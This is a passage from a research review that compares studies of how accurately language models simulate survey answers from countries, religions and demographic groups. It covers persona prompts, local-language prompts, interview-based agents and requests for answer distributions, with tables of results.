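| Model | Local language only | User is from the country | Answer as if from the country | How would someone from there answer? |
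|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

All four models improved slightly when told to answer as if from the country. GPT-5.4's distance from the population's answers fell from 0.344 to 0.313, and to 0.270 when it predicted someone else's answer. These distances cannot fall to zero, because one answer can never match a divided population. If a country splits 55/30/15 over a three-point scale, the best single answer is 0.30 away by this metric. The remaining distance is therefore a poor measure of how wrong the models were, and the study cannot show whether they had learned the range of opinion.

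The gains were largest on religion and in countries whose values differ most visibly from those of the English-speaking world, such as Jordan and Egypt. They were smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States, where asking Qwen3-235B to predict someone's answer moved its responses further from the real distribution. This may be because a country's name prompts a model to change its answer even where the default was already about right. In Durmus and colleagues' Russian example, the model likewise reported a national difference where there was hardly any.

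GPT-5.4 overstated some differences between countries and understated others. It exaggerated how far Indians' trust in institutions exceeds the world average, missed the high trust in China, and moved several low-trust countries towards the middle. Wang found that trust in institutions was among the topics Qwen 2.5 handled best, with correlations near 0.80 for the police, parliament and the legal system. The two results may be compatible because Wang's countries were nearly all European, and trust in Europe may follow governments' familiar reputations in a way that it does not in China.

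### Asking in the local language

The first column of that table suggests that changing the language without naming a country does little to bring a model's answers closer to those of the language's speakers. Answers from three of the four models moved slightly further away, and Gemini's moved slightly closer.

The local language helped more when the prompt also named the society. Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios in the local languages of 16 societies, including Japan, Iran and Rwanda. The table shows the spread between societies in the model's answers as a share of the real spread, and the average correlation with the survey.

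| Model | Spread, English | Spread, local language | Correlation, English | Correlation, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.235 | 0.330 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.145 | 0.268 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.242 | 0.285 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.304 | 0.427 |

Using local languages removed 22 to 69 percent of the shortfall in spread. But more spread is an improvement only if the right societies move in the right directions. Claude Opus 4.6's spread doubled, while its correlation rose by only 0.04.

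The language of a prompt can also change how a model uses a rating scale, whichever society the prompt names. If Turkish prompts produced higher ratings for every country, asking about Turkey in Turkish and Germany in German would create a difference unrelated to Turks or Germans. Eriksson and colleagues tested for this by asking about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When each country was asked about in its own language, the spread of Claude's estimates was 0.80 of the real spread, compared with 0.41 in English. But the share of the real differences that the estimates reproduced barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.41. GPT-5's extra spread did not match the survey any better either. The match improved somewhat in GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but by no more than the margins of error.

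Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested whether models answer more like people from the country where they were made. They gave moral questions to ten Chinese and ten American models, with prompts such as "You are a Chinese national" in English or Chinese. On World Values Survey questions about which acts are justifiable, a persona that matched the human respondents' nationality made the models' answers more similar to theirs by 0.038, and prompting in the respondents' language did so by 0.042. With no persona, the models' answers were more similar to Americans' than to Chinese people's by about 0.30 on the same measure. Chinese models leaned towards American answers almost as strongly as American models did.

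Models built for a particular language had no clear advantage in the World Values Survey study either. Jais, a model specialised in Arabic, did worse than all four general models at predicting answers in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. Its small size may explain this. Still, these results offer little support for the idea that training on more text in the local language would be enough to correct the answers.

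### A study that finds exaggeration

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, seem to contradict all this. They used nearly the same "average human being" prompt as Tao and colleagues and found that the models' answers differed far too much between countries. Four models answered six World Values Survey questions for six countries and 50 personality questions for three. Depending on the model and survey, the divergence between countries was 184 to 501 percent of the human figure, which Chae and colleagues call caricature.

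Much of the conflict may come from the different measures used. Wang and Eriksson and colleagues compared average answers, while Chae and colleagues compared whole distributions, calculating the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each country's answers and the average distribution over all the countries. This divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. It doesn't account for how far apart the options are, so it treats answers of 5 and 6 as just as different as answers of 1 and 10.

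Mode collapse within each country is enough to produce a high score, even when the model's averages for the countries are too close together. Suppose people in two countries give answers all along a ten-point scale, with averages of 4.5 and 6.5, while a model always answers 5 for the first country and 6 for the second. The model has halved the difference between the averages, but its two distributions do not overlap. Its score is 0.31, about 14 times the human figure of 0.022 on Chae and colleagues' six World Values Survey questions.

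This explanation is an inference, since Chae and colleagues do not report the averages that would confirm it. It also cannot explain away all the exaggeration, because one of their questions, on whether most people can be trusted, has only two options, and a model that always gives the majority answer to it can exaggerate the gap between the averages too. Chae and colleagues also note that their measure ignores direction, so two countries could swap places without changing the score.

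A model can therefore make people within each country too alike while making countries too different from each other. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found both errors together in most of the seven models it tested, though its prompts used profiles of several attributes and didn't name a country.

### Ticking a box and writing a paragraph

The clearest caricatures described so far were in written answers. For example, when GPT-4 simulated a nonbinary guitarist, it turned a question about reading music into a story about gender. The averages of survey answers, by contrast, were mostly too close together. No study discussed here gave models the same questions in both formats and measured exaggeration in each, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

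A survey question fixes the topic and allows one number, whereas a model giving a written answer chooses what to mention. If the prompt gives only a nationality, that is the obvious thing to write about. Small tendencies also add up over a long text. If each sentence independently has a 20 percent chance of mentioning a national custom, a ten-sentence answer will mention at least one about 89 percent of the time. A similarly slight tendency in a survey answer might move an average by a fraction of a point.

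The choice of topic could have a similar effect. The models in the norms study reproduced national differences in kissing more accurately than differences in reading a newspaper. The survey counted both equally, but a written answer can focus on the differences people talk about most and omit the dull ones. This would fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4's texts were less caricatured when the topic was more specific.

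Some of the contrast may also arise because the survey studies compare models with real people, while Cheng and colleagues' caricature score does not.

The question format can make a large difference on other tests. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), GPT-4o mini chose the right option on 87.0 percent of multiple-choice questions about the culture of the Igbo, a people of Nigeria, but only 2.3 percent of its open-ended answers were fully correct. The test measured knowledge, so it does not show whether the wrong answers exaggerated anything. Eren and colleagues also warn that better answers to survey questions do not necessarily mean better behaviour in open-ended writing.

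But free text does not always exaggerate national differences. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other models rated how individualist the advice was, from 1 to 5. Naming the user's country made the advice less individualist in all three models, but it was still 0.76 points more individualist on average than survey answers from the same countries. The exception was Japan, where the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers.

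The comparison with the survey is doubtful. Jeripity Venkata lists question 45 of the World Values Survey as about divorce and question 75 as about gender roles. But Chae and colleagues, who used the same wave, list question 45 as about respect for authority, and *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* groups question 75 with questions about trust in institutions. If the benchmark came from the wrong questions, neither the 0.76 nor the Japanese exception means much. A judge's score of 3 for a page of advice also may not be equivalent to a 3 calculated from survey answers.

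The prompts' effects on the advice do not depend on that benchmark. When the prompt named the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice slightly less individualist and Gemini 2.5 Flash's slightly more individualist, and had no clear effect on GPT-5.4's. Using the local language also changed ratings of everyday norms without reliably moving them in one direction.

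### Religious labels

None of these experiments tested a religious label on its own, so their numbers do not apply to a prompt such as "answer as a Muslim". The World Values Survey study's largest gains were on questions about religion, but its prompts named countries.

A religious label might well affect answers differently from a country name. It almost implies the answer to some questions, such as whether the speaker believes in God, so a model is unlikely to stay near a secular default on those. The label gives much less information about trust, work or income, and on those questions the model would have to average over believers in many countries.

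One result suggests that this average could hide large differences. Eriksson and colleagues compared Algeria and Saudi Arabia, two mostly Muslim countries that had used the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the differences between the two countries, in English or in Arabic. If models do not reproduce these differences when the prompt names the country, they are unlikely to represent the variety among Muslims when the prompt names only the religion.

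## Whether describing the person more fully removes the stereotype

If the four-step argument is right, adding facts about the speaker should reduce stereotyping. Wang's longer profiles did not consistently improve a model's national averages, but an average can be right even if every simulated person is a stereotype. A better test is to compare simulated individuals and small groups with real ones, and the result depends mostly on which facts the prompt adds.

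### Cultural cues and irrelevant cues

When a prompt mentions a country, a model's answer may change simply because the prompt is different. Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, tested for this by giving four models some prompts with cultural cues and others with cues unrelated to culture. Both kinds of cue significantly changed the answers of all the models except GPT-4, even on questions meant to have nothing to do with culture.

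Some of the supposedly neutral questions turned out to depend on culture, so changes in those answers may have been reasonable. That doesn't explain why irrelevant cues had an effect. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that cultural prompts are a doubtful way to reveal bias in models that react to arbitrary cues.

*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) reports a similar test on rating tasks. Irrelevant information sometimes changed the ratings more than demographic information did, but the choice of irrelevant detail made little difference. Demographic details had more systematic effects. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used a fact about the speaker, though the evidence is stronger if the change brings the answer closer to real people's answers.

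How a prompt conveys a fact can also matter. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, asked five open models to describe themselves as members of 15 groups defined by race and gender. Some prompts stated the identity directly, while others implied it with a title and surname such as "Ms. Gonzalez" or revealed it through interview questions and answers. Names and interviews led to fewer stereotypes and better matches with real survey answers. As with the names Wang and colleagues tried, the improvement came without any more facts about the person's life or opinions.

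Even so, two of the five models matched the survey answers less closely than random answers would have. Models simulating Hispanic people also answered English prompts in another language up to 10.5 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.8 percent for the other racial groups.

### Adding a second and third attribute

In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) tested whether models combine several facts about a person. They used 15 rounds of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a US survey. Each profile gave one to three attributes out of age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education. They compared eight models' answers with those of every real group that had at least 20 respondents. In the main test, the models had to distribute 1,000 imaginary people who fit the profile across the answer options, so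 they were not forced to answer as one person.

When real people belong to two groups, their opinions differ from the national average by roughly the sum of the two groups' differences. For example, if 40 percent of Americans, 50 percent of Republicans and 30 percent of Black Americans agree with a statement, about 40 percent of Black Republicans should agree, because Republicans are 10 points above the national figure and Black Americans are 10 points below it. A model would estimate 50 percent if it ignored race and 30 percent if it ignored party.

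Simulated answers also contain errors, so it is hard to tell from the answers alone which attributes a model used. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore used the errors to infer which ones it used. A model that makes one characteristic mistake about Black respondents and another about Republicans should make both about Black Republicans if it uses both attributes. The table gives an invented example, with errors in percentage points.

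| Model's error | Agree | Unsure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black respondents | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Republicans | 0 | +8 | −8 |
| Sum of the two | +10 | −2 | −8 |
| Black Republicans | +1 | +8 | −9 |

The cosine similarity between the last row and the Republican row is 0.99, compared with 0.42 for the sum. This model treated Black Republicans as Republicans, and their race had almost no effect.

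In the real data, a single attribute matched the error better than the sum did in 75 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the model. The newest models did no better, with 79.1 percent for GPT-5.5 and 77.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, though the researchers tested these two on only two waves.

These percentages need calibration because the comparison favours single attributes. It sets the sum against the better of two single attributes, and random variation between runs can raise the score of either one. The margins are also small. For GPT-4o-mini, the median similarity was 0.96 for the better single attribute and 0.94 for the sum. Even an unrelated attribute reached 0.84, because a model makes similar errors about different groups.

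Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured this advantage by building artificial cases from GPT-4o-mini's own errors and adding the variation they had seen between repeated runs. A single attribute won 40.3 percent of the time even when the true error was exactly the sum, and 84.3 percent of the time when the true error came from one attribute alone. GPT-4o-mini's actual figure was 78.4 percent, which is 87 percent of the way from perfect addition (40.3) to complete loss of one attribute (84.3). When each model was calibrated on its own variation between runs, all eight fell between 83 and 95 percent on this scale.

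A third attribute added almost nothing. The sum of all three gave the best match in only 8 to 10 percent of cases, but a model that added the attributes perfectly would have reached about 67 percent. Real groups became more distinctive as attributes were added, and their squared distance from the general population grew 2.5 times from one attribute to three.

Better instructions did not help. Telling GPT-4o-mini to take both identities into account changed the single-attribute share from 79.4 to 79.5 percent, and having it reason step by step changed the share to 79.0 percent. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same two changes raised the share from 79.7 to 83.1 and 85.5 percent. Asking for one simulated person at a time produced much the same result as asking for 1,000.

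### Which attribute the models drop

If a model has to ignore an attribute, it should ignore the one that has less influence on real opinion. The models kept the more influential attribute in 53 to 58 percent of cases, only 3 to 7 points more often than chance would produce.

In the survey, religion had the strongest influence on opinion in most waves, and race had the strongest on crime and the economy. But the models kept race 9.5 points and religion 5 points less often than their real influence warranted, while they kept gender 12.5 points too often. The shortfall was largest for minority identities. GPT-4o-mini kept "Black", "Hispanic", "Jewish" and "atheist" about 19 to 23 points less often than it should have, but kept "White" 16 points too often.

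Post-training doesn't seem to cause the loss of attributes. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B already kept race 10.8 points less often than it should have, and the assistant version was about the same. Mistral's 7B model showed the same pattern. Post-training did make mode collapse much worse in models of this size, so mode collapse and the loss of attributes may have different origins.

Dropping attributes reduced the models' accuracy surprisingly little, because their answers about single attributes were already poor. For two-attribute profiles, the average total variation distance between GPT-4o-mini's answers and the real ones was 0.238. Adding up the model's own single-attribute answers gave a slightly worse distance of 0.247, while adding up the real single-attribute answers gave 0.062. GPT-5.5's errors were 34 to 38 percent smaller than GPT-4o-mini's on the same data, though it dropped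 attributes just as often. Much of the error therefore depends on what a model has learned about each group, and listing more groups in the prompt does not correct it.

The study also tested religious labels on their own, and these exaggerated the size of group differences much less than gender or party labels did. On average, GPT-4o-mini's answers for a religious group differed from its answers for the general population by 0.093, close to the real difference of 0.088. The model nearly doubled the real differences for gender, from 0.039 to 0.074, and for party, from 0.071 to 0.130. A difference of the right size can still be in the wrong direction. All the respondents were also Americans, so the results provide little evidence about "Muslim" as a label for people in many countries.

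Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that GPT-4o-mini spread the answers within each group more widely than real people did, and for that reason they describe the simulations as "a hedge, not a caricature". Roughly half of the extra spread came from the model giving too much weight to refusals to answer. The model also exaggerated the differences between groups for gender and party, a form of caricature that a wide spread within groups does not rule out.

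### Personas made from values

Abels and colleagues' value personas describe a person's opinions rather than demographic facts, which are only indirect evidence of what someone thinks. Each persona is based on a real World Values Survey respondent's answers to ten items, on matters such as religion, authority and family, that underlie a well-known map of cultural values. A language model turns each answer into a sentence beginning with "You", and these sentences together form the persona. The researchers then give the model under test the persona and a new question, and record the probability it assigns to each option. Averaging these probabilities over many personas from one country, such as Moldova, gives a prediction for that country.

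Abels and colleagues tested this with twelve models, using 35 other questions from the survey in ten countries. Value personas were more accurate than country labels and demographic profiles for most combinations of model and country. Accuracy improved most for countries such as Ghana, which probably appear less in training text, while the models already did fairly well on Britain. Once a persona described someone's values, adding their nationality made only a modest difference, so nationality seems to serve largely as a rough substitute for information about values.

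Some of the new questions were close to the old ones (both sets dealt with religion, for example), so the results are less impressive than predictions about an entirely new subject would be. They also concern national averages, and the researchers warn that the method may not predict individuals accurately.

More detail can also bring in new stereotypes. A sentence saying that a person opposes homosexuality might lead a model to assume that the person is conservative in every other way. Abels and colleagues therefore told the model that wrote the sentences to guard against such inferences, and personas written without this precaution were less accurate. Individual facts could also make predictions worse. An item on whether people put self-expression ahead of material security improved predictions for Japan and Sweden but worsened them for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

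The answers still varied much less than those of real people, so the researchers added a calibration step. They raised the temperature to spread out the probabilities, then multiplied each one by exp(β*r*), where *r* is the option's number on the scale, and chose β to keep the average answer where it was. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 10, 88 and 2 percent to the three points of a scale, so the average answer is 1.92. A temperature of 2 changes the probabilities to 23, 67 and 10 percent and lowers the average to 1.87. The multiplication then changes them to 20, 68 and 12 percent, which restores the average to 1.92.

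The calibrated answers were about as varied as human ones. But the researchers set the temperature for each question by comparing the model with real people on the other questions, so the information about how much people differ came from the survey rather than from the personas alone.

### Personas made from shopping and film reviews

Researchers often have no survey answers from the people they want to simulate. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, used other records instead, including shopping histories, film reviews and answers to unrelated surveys. A model wrote a persona from each person's record and guessed the person's demographics. For each group, such as women or people over 65, the researchers then averaged the answers from 30 personas in that group.

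These personas rarely did better than a single demographic fact such as "You are Male". On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, the average distance from the real answers was 0.151 with one such fact, 0.163 with personas from shopping histories, and 0.169 with personas from film reviews, the same as with no information. The extra text contained a lot about a person's taste but apparently little about their politics or family values.

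Some of the failure came from wrong guesses about demographics, which put personas into the wrong groups. Using people's real demographics reduced the error, in one case from 0.184 to 0.159, but it was still higher than with the single fact alone. When the persona writer was also given the real demographics, its descriptions sometimes focused on them at the expense of interests and habits, so a longer description can end up repeating the label.

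Personas worked better when they came from the same survey as the test questions. With 80 percent of the questions available for writing personas, the error on the remaining questions was 0.111, 0.139 and 0.153 in three trials, compared with 0.131, 0.147 and 0.169 for the single fact. As with the value personas, a record of someone's opinions helped predict their other opinions.

### Agents built from interviews

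Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected far more detail in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults about their life story and views on society. The participants then took surveys and answered most of the questions again two weeks later. The researchers gave a model different information about each person and checked how often it predicted that person's answers. A 2026 revision of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the revision's results on 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

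| Source of the prediction | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given demographics | 60.4% |
| Model given a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Model given answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The demographic profiles did hardly better than always giving the most common answer. This seems to be mostly because demographics reveal little about how a person will answer. A smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached only 62.2 percent when given just a person's demographics, compared with 75.2 percent when given their interview and survey answers. Step 1 of the argument is right that a few group labels don't determine most of an individual's opinions, and a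 detailed account of the person supplies some of the missing information.

The original version used an older model and divided each accuracy by the participants' own consistency. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports results on this measure of about 85 percent with interviews and about 70 percent with demographics. The same calculation on the new figures gives roughly 87 and 76 percent, so interviews still have an advantage, but a smaller one.

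Park and colleagues also tested directly for stereotyping, by checking whether a simulation's answers matched the real person's more often than they matched a prediction from that person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations from short self-descriptions matched the demographic prediction more often, by 15.6 points. Simulations from interviews and survey answers matched the person more often, by 3.6 points. The richer prompts also weakened the link between simulated people's opinions and their ideology. The link's average strength was 0.57 with demographics and 0.38 with the full information, compared with 0.26 among real people, so the simulated people were still too politically consistent.

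Interviews did not improve predictions of how participants behaved in economic games, where they decided how to share or invest real money. A person's account of their life may not show how they behave when being generous costs them money.

Later tests have been less encouraging. For *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each and then gave them 25 dilemmas, such as choices between competing obligations. GPT-5 correctly predicted 40.0 percent of their answers from the full interview and 39.2 percent with no information about them. Always choosing the other participants' most common answer would have been correct 40.7 percent of the time.

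The sample was small, but large enough to make an improvement of more than about three points unlikely. Another model checked the interviews behind the wrong predictions and, in 85 percent of cases, found nothing that favoured the person's real choice. In the study by Park and colleagues, by contrast, the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four more in ten. The two results are compatible if an interview helps only where it contains evidence about the question. Su and colleagues also cite Peng and colleagues, who found that simulations from full personas were no more accurate than those from demographics.

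### Variety from the profiles and variety from the model

Simulated answers can vary because the prompts describe different people or because the model gives different answers to the same prompt. A rich collection of profiles can therefore produce varied answers even if repeating any one prompt always produces the same answer.

This can make a simulated population look right overall even when every group in it is stereotyped. Suppose half a country's people live in cities and half in villages, and that 80 percent of the city people and 20 percent of the villagers answer yes to a question, so the whole country splits 50/50. A collapsed model given only where each person lives would answer yes for every city person and no for every villager. The total would still be 50/50, but the gap between city and village would grow from 60 points to 100.

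The Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and answer some questions almost unanimously. These problems can persist when each simulation represents a particular real person. Pew's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) finds that such "digital twins" estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

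Studies of added detail often mix the two kinds of variety. Yao and colleagues, for instance, asked for cultural answers up to 20 times at a temperature of 1, so any variety came from the model. They ran each demographic profile once at a temperature of 0.2, so most of the variety came from differences between profiles. Comparing the two spreads would not show whether the demographic details made the model's answers less repetitive.

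In the study by Park and colleagues, the model simulated the same 1,052 people with every type of prompt, so the number of people cannot explain the difference in results between prompts. The standard deviation of the model's answers was 0.70 times the human figure when the prompts gave demographics, and 0.87 times when they gave interviews and survey answers. The richer descriptions evidently helped the model tell people apart, but its answers still varied less than those of the real people.

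A model's answers should vary more when the prompt contains less information about the person. The participants repeated their own answers 79.5 percent of the time after two weeks, so a model given a nearly complete description of someone should usually repeat its answers too. If the prompt specifies only "Japanese", the answers should vary about as much as they do across the whole country. A researcher who already has a good survey of Japan can supply part of that variety by using real profiles, but someone who types "answer as a Japanese person" relies on the model for all of it.

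## Asking for the range of answers instead of one person's answer

Someone who types "answer as a Japanese person" could instead ask, "What percentage of Japanese people would choose each option?" This distribution request keeps the label and adds no information about the speaker, so if a bare label forced a stereotype, the percentages should be about as distorted as the simulated answers.

### Describing a group and speaking for it

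The comparison between the two requests comes from Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto's *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024). They gave five assistant models questions from American surveys, cross-national surveys and a new survey about the books people would like to read. The prompts named a group, such as Democrats.

The researchers obtained each model's distribution of answers in up to three ways: reading the probabilities of the option letters, having the model write 30 answers in a row, or asking it to state the percentages. The table shows the average total variation distance between the model's distribution and the group's real answers. Giving every option an equal share would score 0.363.

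| Model | Option probabilities | 30 answers in a row | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Anthropic Haiku | | 0.309 | 0.254 |
| Anthropic Opus | | 0.325 | 0.226 |

Meister and colleagues define the knowledge-to-simulation gap as the percentage by which the error of the 30 answers exceeds the error of the stated percentages. For GPT-4, these errors were 0.278 and 0.229, a gap of 21 percent. The gap ranged from 9 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44 percent for Opus.

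Some of this gap may be sampling noise, since 30 random draws from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. If the two errors are independent, they combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares. Noise would then raise GPT-3.5's error from 0.291 to about 0.313, which would explain nearly all of its gap. It would raise Opus's error from 0.226 to only about 0.25, well short of 0.325.

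The averages also include prompts that supplied the group's real answers to five similar questions, so they probably overstate how well the models do with a label alone.

The option probabilities did worst, and Meister and colleagues conclude that studies relying on them have underestimated the models. Durmus and colleagues' Russian example came from such probabilities, so it may understate how much information their model had about Russian opinion.

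### When describing helps most

Jang and colleagues found the same advantage for descriptions in GPT-4o, and it persists in newer models. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on describing a population and on simulating its members one at a time, using economic games and a personality questionnaire. Most general-purpose models were more accurate when describing the population. Models that ranked higher on one task tended to rank higher on the other (correlation 0.51).

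The questionnaire results also show how the advantage depends on the information the model has about each simulated person. The figures below are the average distance a model's answers would have to move along a five-point scale to match the human answers.

| Information about each simulated person | Claude Opus 5, simulating | Claude Opus 5, describing | Gemini 3.1 Pro, simulating | Gemini 3.1 Pro, describing |
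|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Answers to earlier questions | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Answers to the 49 other questions | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

All 13 general-purpose models in the comparison did better by describing the distribution of answers when they were given only demographics. When given 49 other answers from each person, 12 of the 13 did better by simulating individuals, presumably because the profiles then supplied the variety. A label-only prompt gives even less information about the speaker than the demographic prompts did, so asking for a distribution should help most there. However, the comparison didn't test prompts that named only a nationality.

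One model, Centaur-70B, reversed the pattern. Its developers trained it on data from psychology experiments, and it ranked second at simulating distributions and last at describing them. The gap therefore depends on a model's training.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares three base models with the assistants made from them to measure the effect of post-training. The prompts used 59 questions about the economy from a Pew survey and named either no group or a single one, such as Republicans, upper-income people or Protestants. When simulating, the models replied in their own words as interviewees, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's options. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers. An even split across the options would score 0.271.

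| Model | Simulating | Describing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-14B, assistant | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo-3 7B, assistant | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo-3 32B, assistant | 0.427 | 0.185 |

Post-training made all three models much worse at simulating and two of them somewhat better at describing. In the largest pair, the base model was better at simulating every group, including Protestants, the only religious group. The same label therefore gave quite different results depending on the model's training and the task.

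The simulating assistants also made the groups about twice as different from each other as they really are, while the base models showed about 70 percent of the real differences. Grief-Albert and colleagues read the doubling as a sign of stereotyped personas. Mode collapse may cause some of it, as in Chae and colleagues' results, because both studies compared whole distributions.

### Forty simulated Turks and one question about Turkey

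Asking for a distribution can also produce too much variety. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, compared the two methods using profiles of 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey. In one, a model received 40 of these profiles per run, one at a time, and chose each person's reaction to a described situation. In the other, Özkan asked the same model for the whole population's distribution of reactions and averaged three replies.

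Over 20 runs, the most popular option received 69 percent of the simulated people's choices on average, compared with 36 percent in the stated distributions. Measured by entropy, the simulated choices were about as varied as an even split between 2.2 options, and the stated distributions as an even split between 4.3. The simulated choices tended to be more concentrated in situations with one obviously sensible answer, but they were also concentrated in matters of taste, such as a question about food in which 96 percent of the simulated people made the same choice.

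This result compares two outputs of one model. No Turkish respondents had reacted to these situations, so it cannot show which method was closer to the truth, and Özkan does not claim that it does.

A separate test against real survey answers suggests that simulated answers vary too little and stated distributions vary too much. Across three models, the standard deviation was 0.40 to 0.56 times the human figure for simulated answers and 1.26 to 1.37 times for stated distributions. The stated distributions still matched the real shares better, by about 7 to 10 percentage points. If the same errors affected the described situations, the true share of the most popular option would probably be between 36 and 69 percent.

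Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3 left the simulated spread at about half the human one. Özkan argues that temperature varies the answers to a single prompt, while the missing variety is between people. The excess spread in the stated distributions was easier to correct. Sharpening them lowered accuracy by four points because it moved the average answer, but a correction that kept the average in place reduced the spread to 1.11 times the human figure and improved accuracy by 2.1 points.

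### Knowledge or recall

Özkan also asked the model for the vote shares in a past national election. Its answer was 0.051 away from the official result, closer than the survey respondents' own reports of how they had voted (0.095). The official result was almost certainly in the model's training data. When the model voted on behalf of individual respondents instead, the largest party received 88.0 percent of the votes, compared with its actual 42.6 percent. The respondents' profiles left out their party preferences, and supporters of two quite different parties had given nearly the same answers about their values.

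Recalling published answers is fine when a user only wants to know what Turks think, but often nobody has published answers for smaller groups. In Özkan's tests, asking the model about a subgroup gave less accurate results than reusing its national figures. A relevant change to the prompt moved the average answer by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, but an irrelevant change moved it by 1.49. So a model that gives different figures for villagers and city people may only be reacting to the different wording.

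Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, found a similar limit. Doudkin works for Minds AI Labs and discloses a commercial interest in simulated survey panels, although the results mostly count against the usual way of validating them. The main analysis covers two American surveys and one German survey in which people could tick more than one option. Each panel had up to 500 simulated people, and the prompt gave four facts about each person, such as gender, age band, region and education.

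Asking a model directly what percentage of the population would tick each option, with no simulated people, gave an average error of 6.27 percentage points. Panels of simulated people who ticked options had an error of 12.39 and did worse in all nine comparisons. When each simulated person instead gave a probability for every option, the error was 5.34, so the improvement did not come from leaving out the people. The 5.34 figure includes a correction for the German survey, where people could choose at most two issues. Two models had given probabilities there that added up to more than 600 percent, so Doudkin scaled them down to the allowed total.

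Doudkin then calculated the real answers of three American subgroups from raw survey data, since no published table gave them. The average error was now 7.47 points for the direct question and 7.65 for the better of the two panel methods. Repeating the national figures for every subgroup would have given a smaller error, 7.00 points. That should have been easy to beat, because Doudkin had deliberately picked subgroups that differed a lot from the country as a whole.

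Pollsters publish figures for nationalities and large religions far more often than for subgroups like these. A request about "Japanese people" may well work better than one about young, rural Japanese Buddhists for that reason, though how much better would depend on the question.

### Answers that no simulated person gives

An average error can hide the complete absence of some answers. Doudkin's main analysis covered 128 pairings of a model with an answer option, and in 66 of them no simulated person chose the option. Two of five models simulated no American who had visited an emergency room, though 22.1 percent of real respondents had. Two of three models simulated no German who named immigration as an important issue, though 23 percent of real Germans did.

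When the simulated people gave probabilities, none of the 128 places was empty. One person who gives an option a 1 percent chance is enough to fill a place, so this contrast is less impressive than it sounds. It shows that the model can express a rare answer, but not whether any simulated person would ever choose it.

The prompt told the model to answer according to what was "typical and plausible" for someone with the listed traits. Doudkin tested whether this wording was at fault, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and a list of 13 life events, including getting married and becoming a victim of crime. One version of the prompt removed the phrase. Another told the model that the speaker was one person drawn at random and that such people differ.

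| Instruction | Events nobody ticked | People giving the most common set of answers | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and plausible | 8 | 35% | 9.35 |
| Phrase removed | 8 | 58% | 9.01 |
| One person drawn at random | 8 | 41% | 7.80 |

The random-person wording reduced the error, but neither change reduced the number of missing events. Without the word "typical", the answers became more alike. The test covered only one model and one set of questions, but it is evidence against the idea that models give typical answers mainly because researchers ask for them.

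### Recognising a group from its answers

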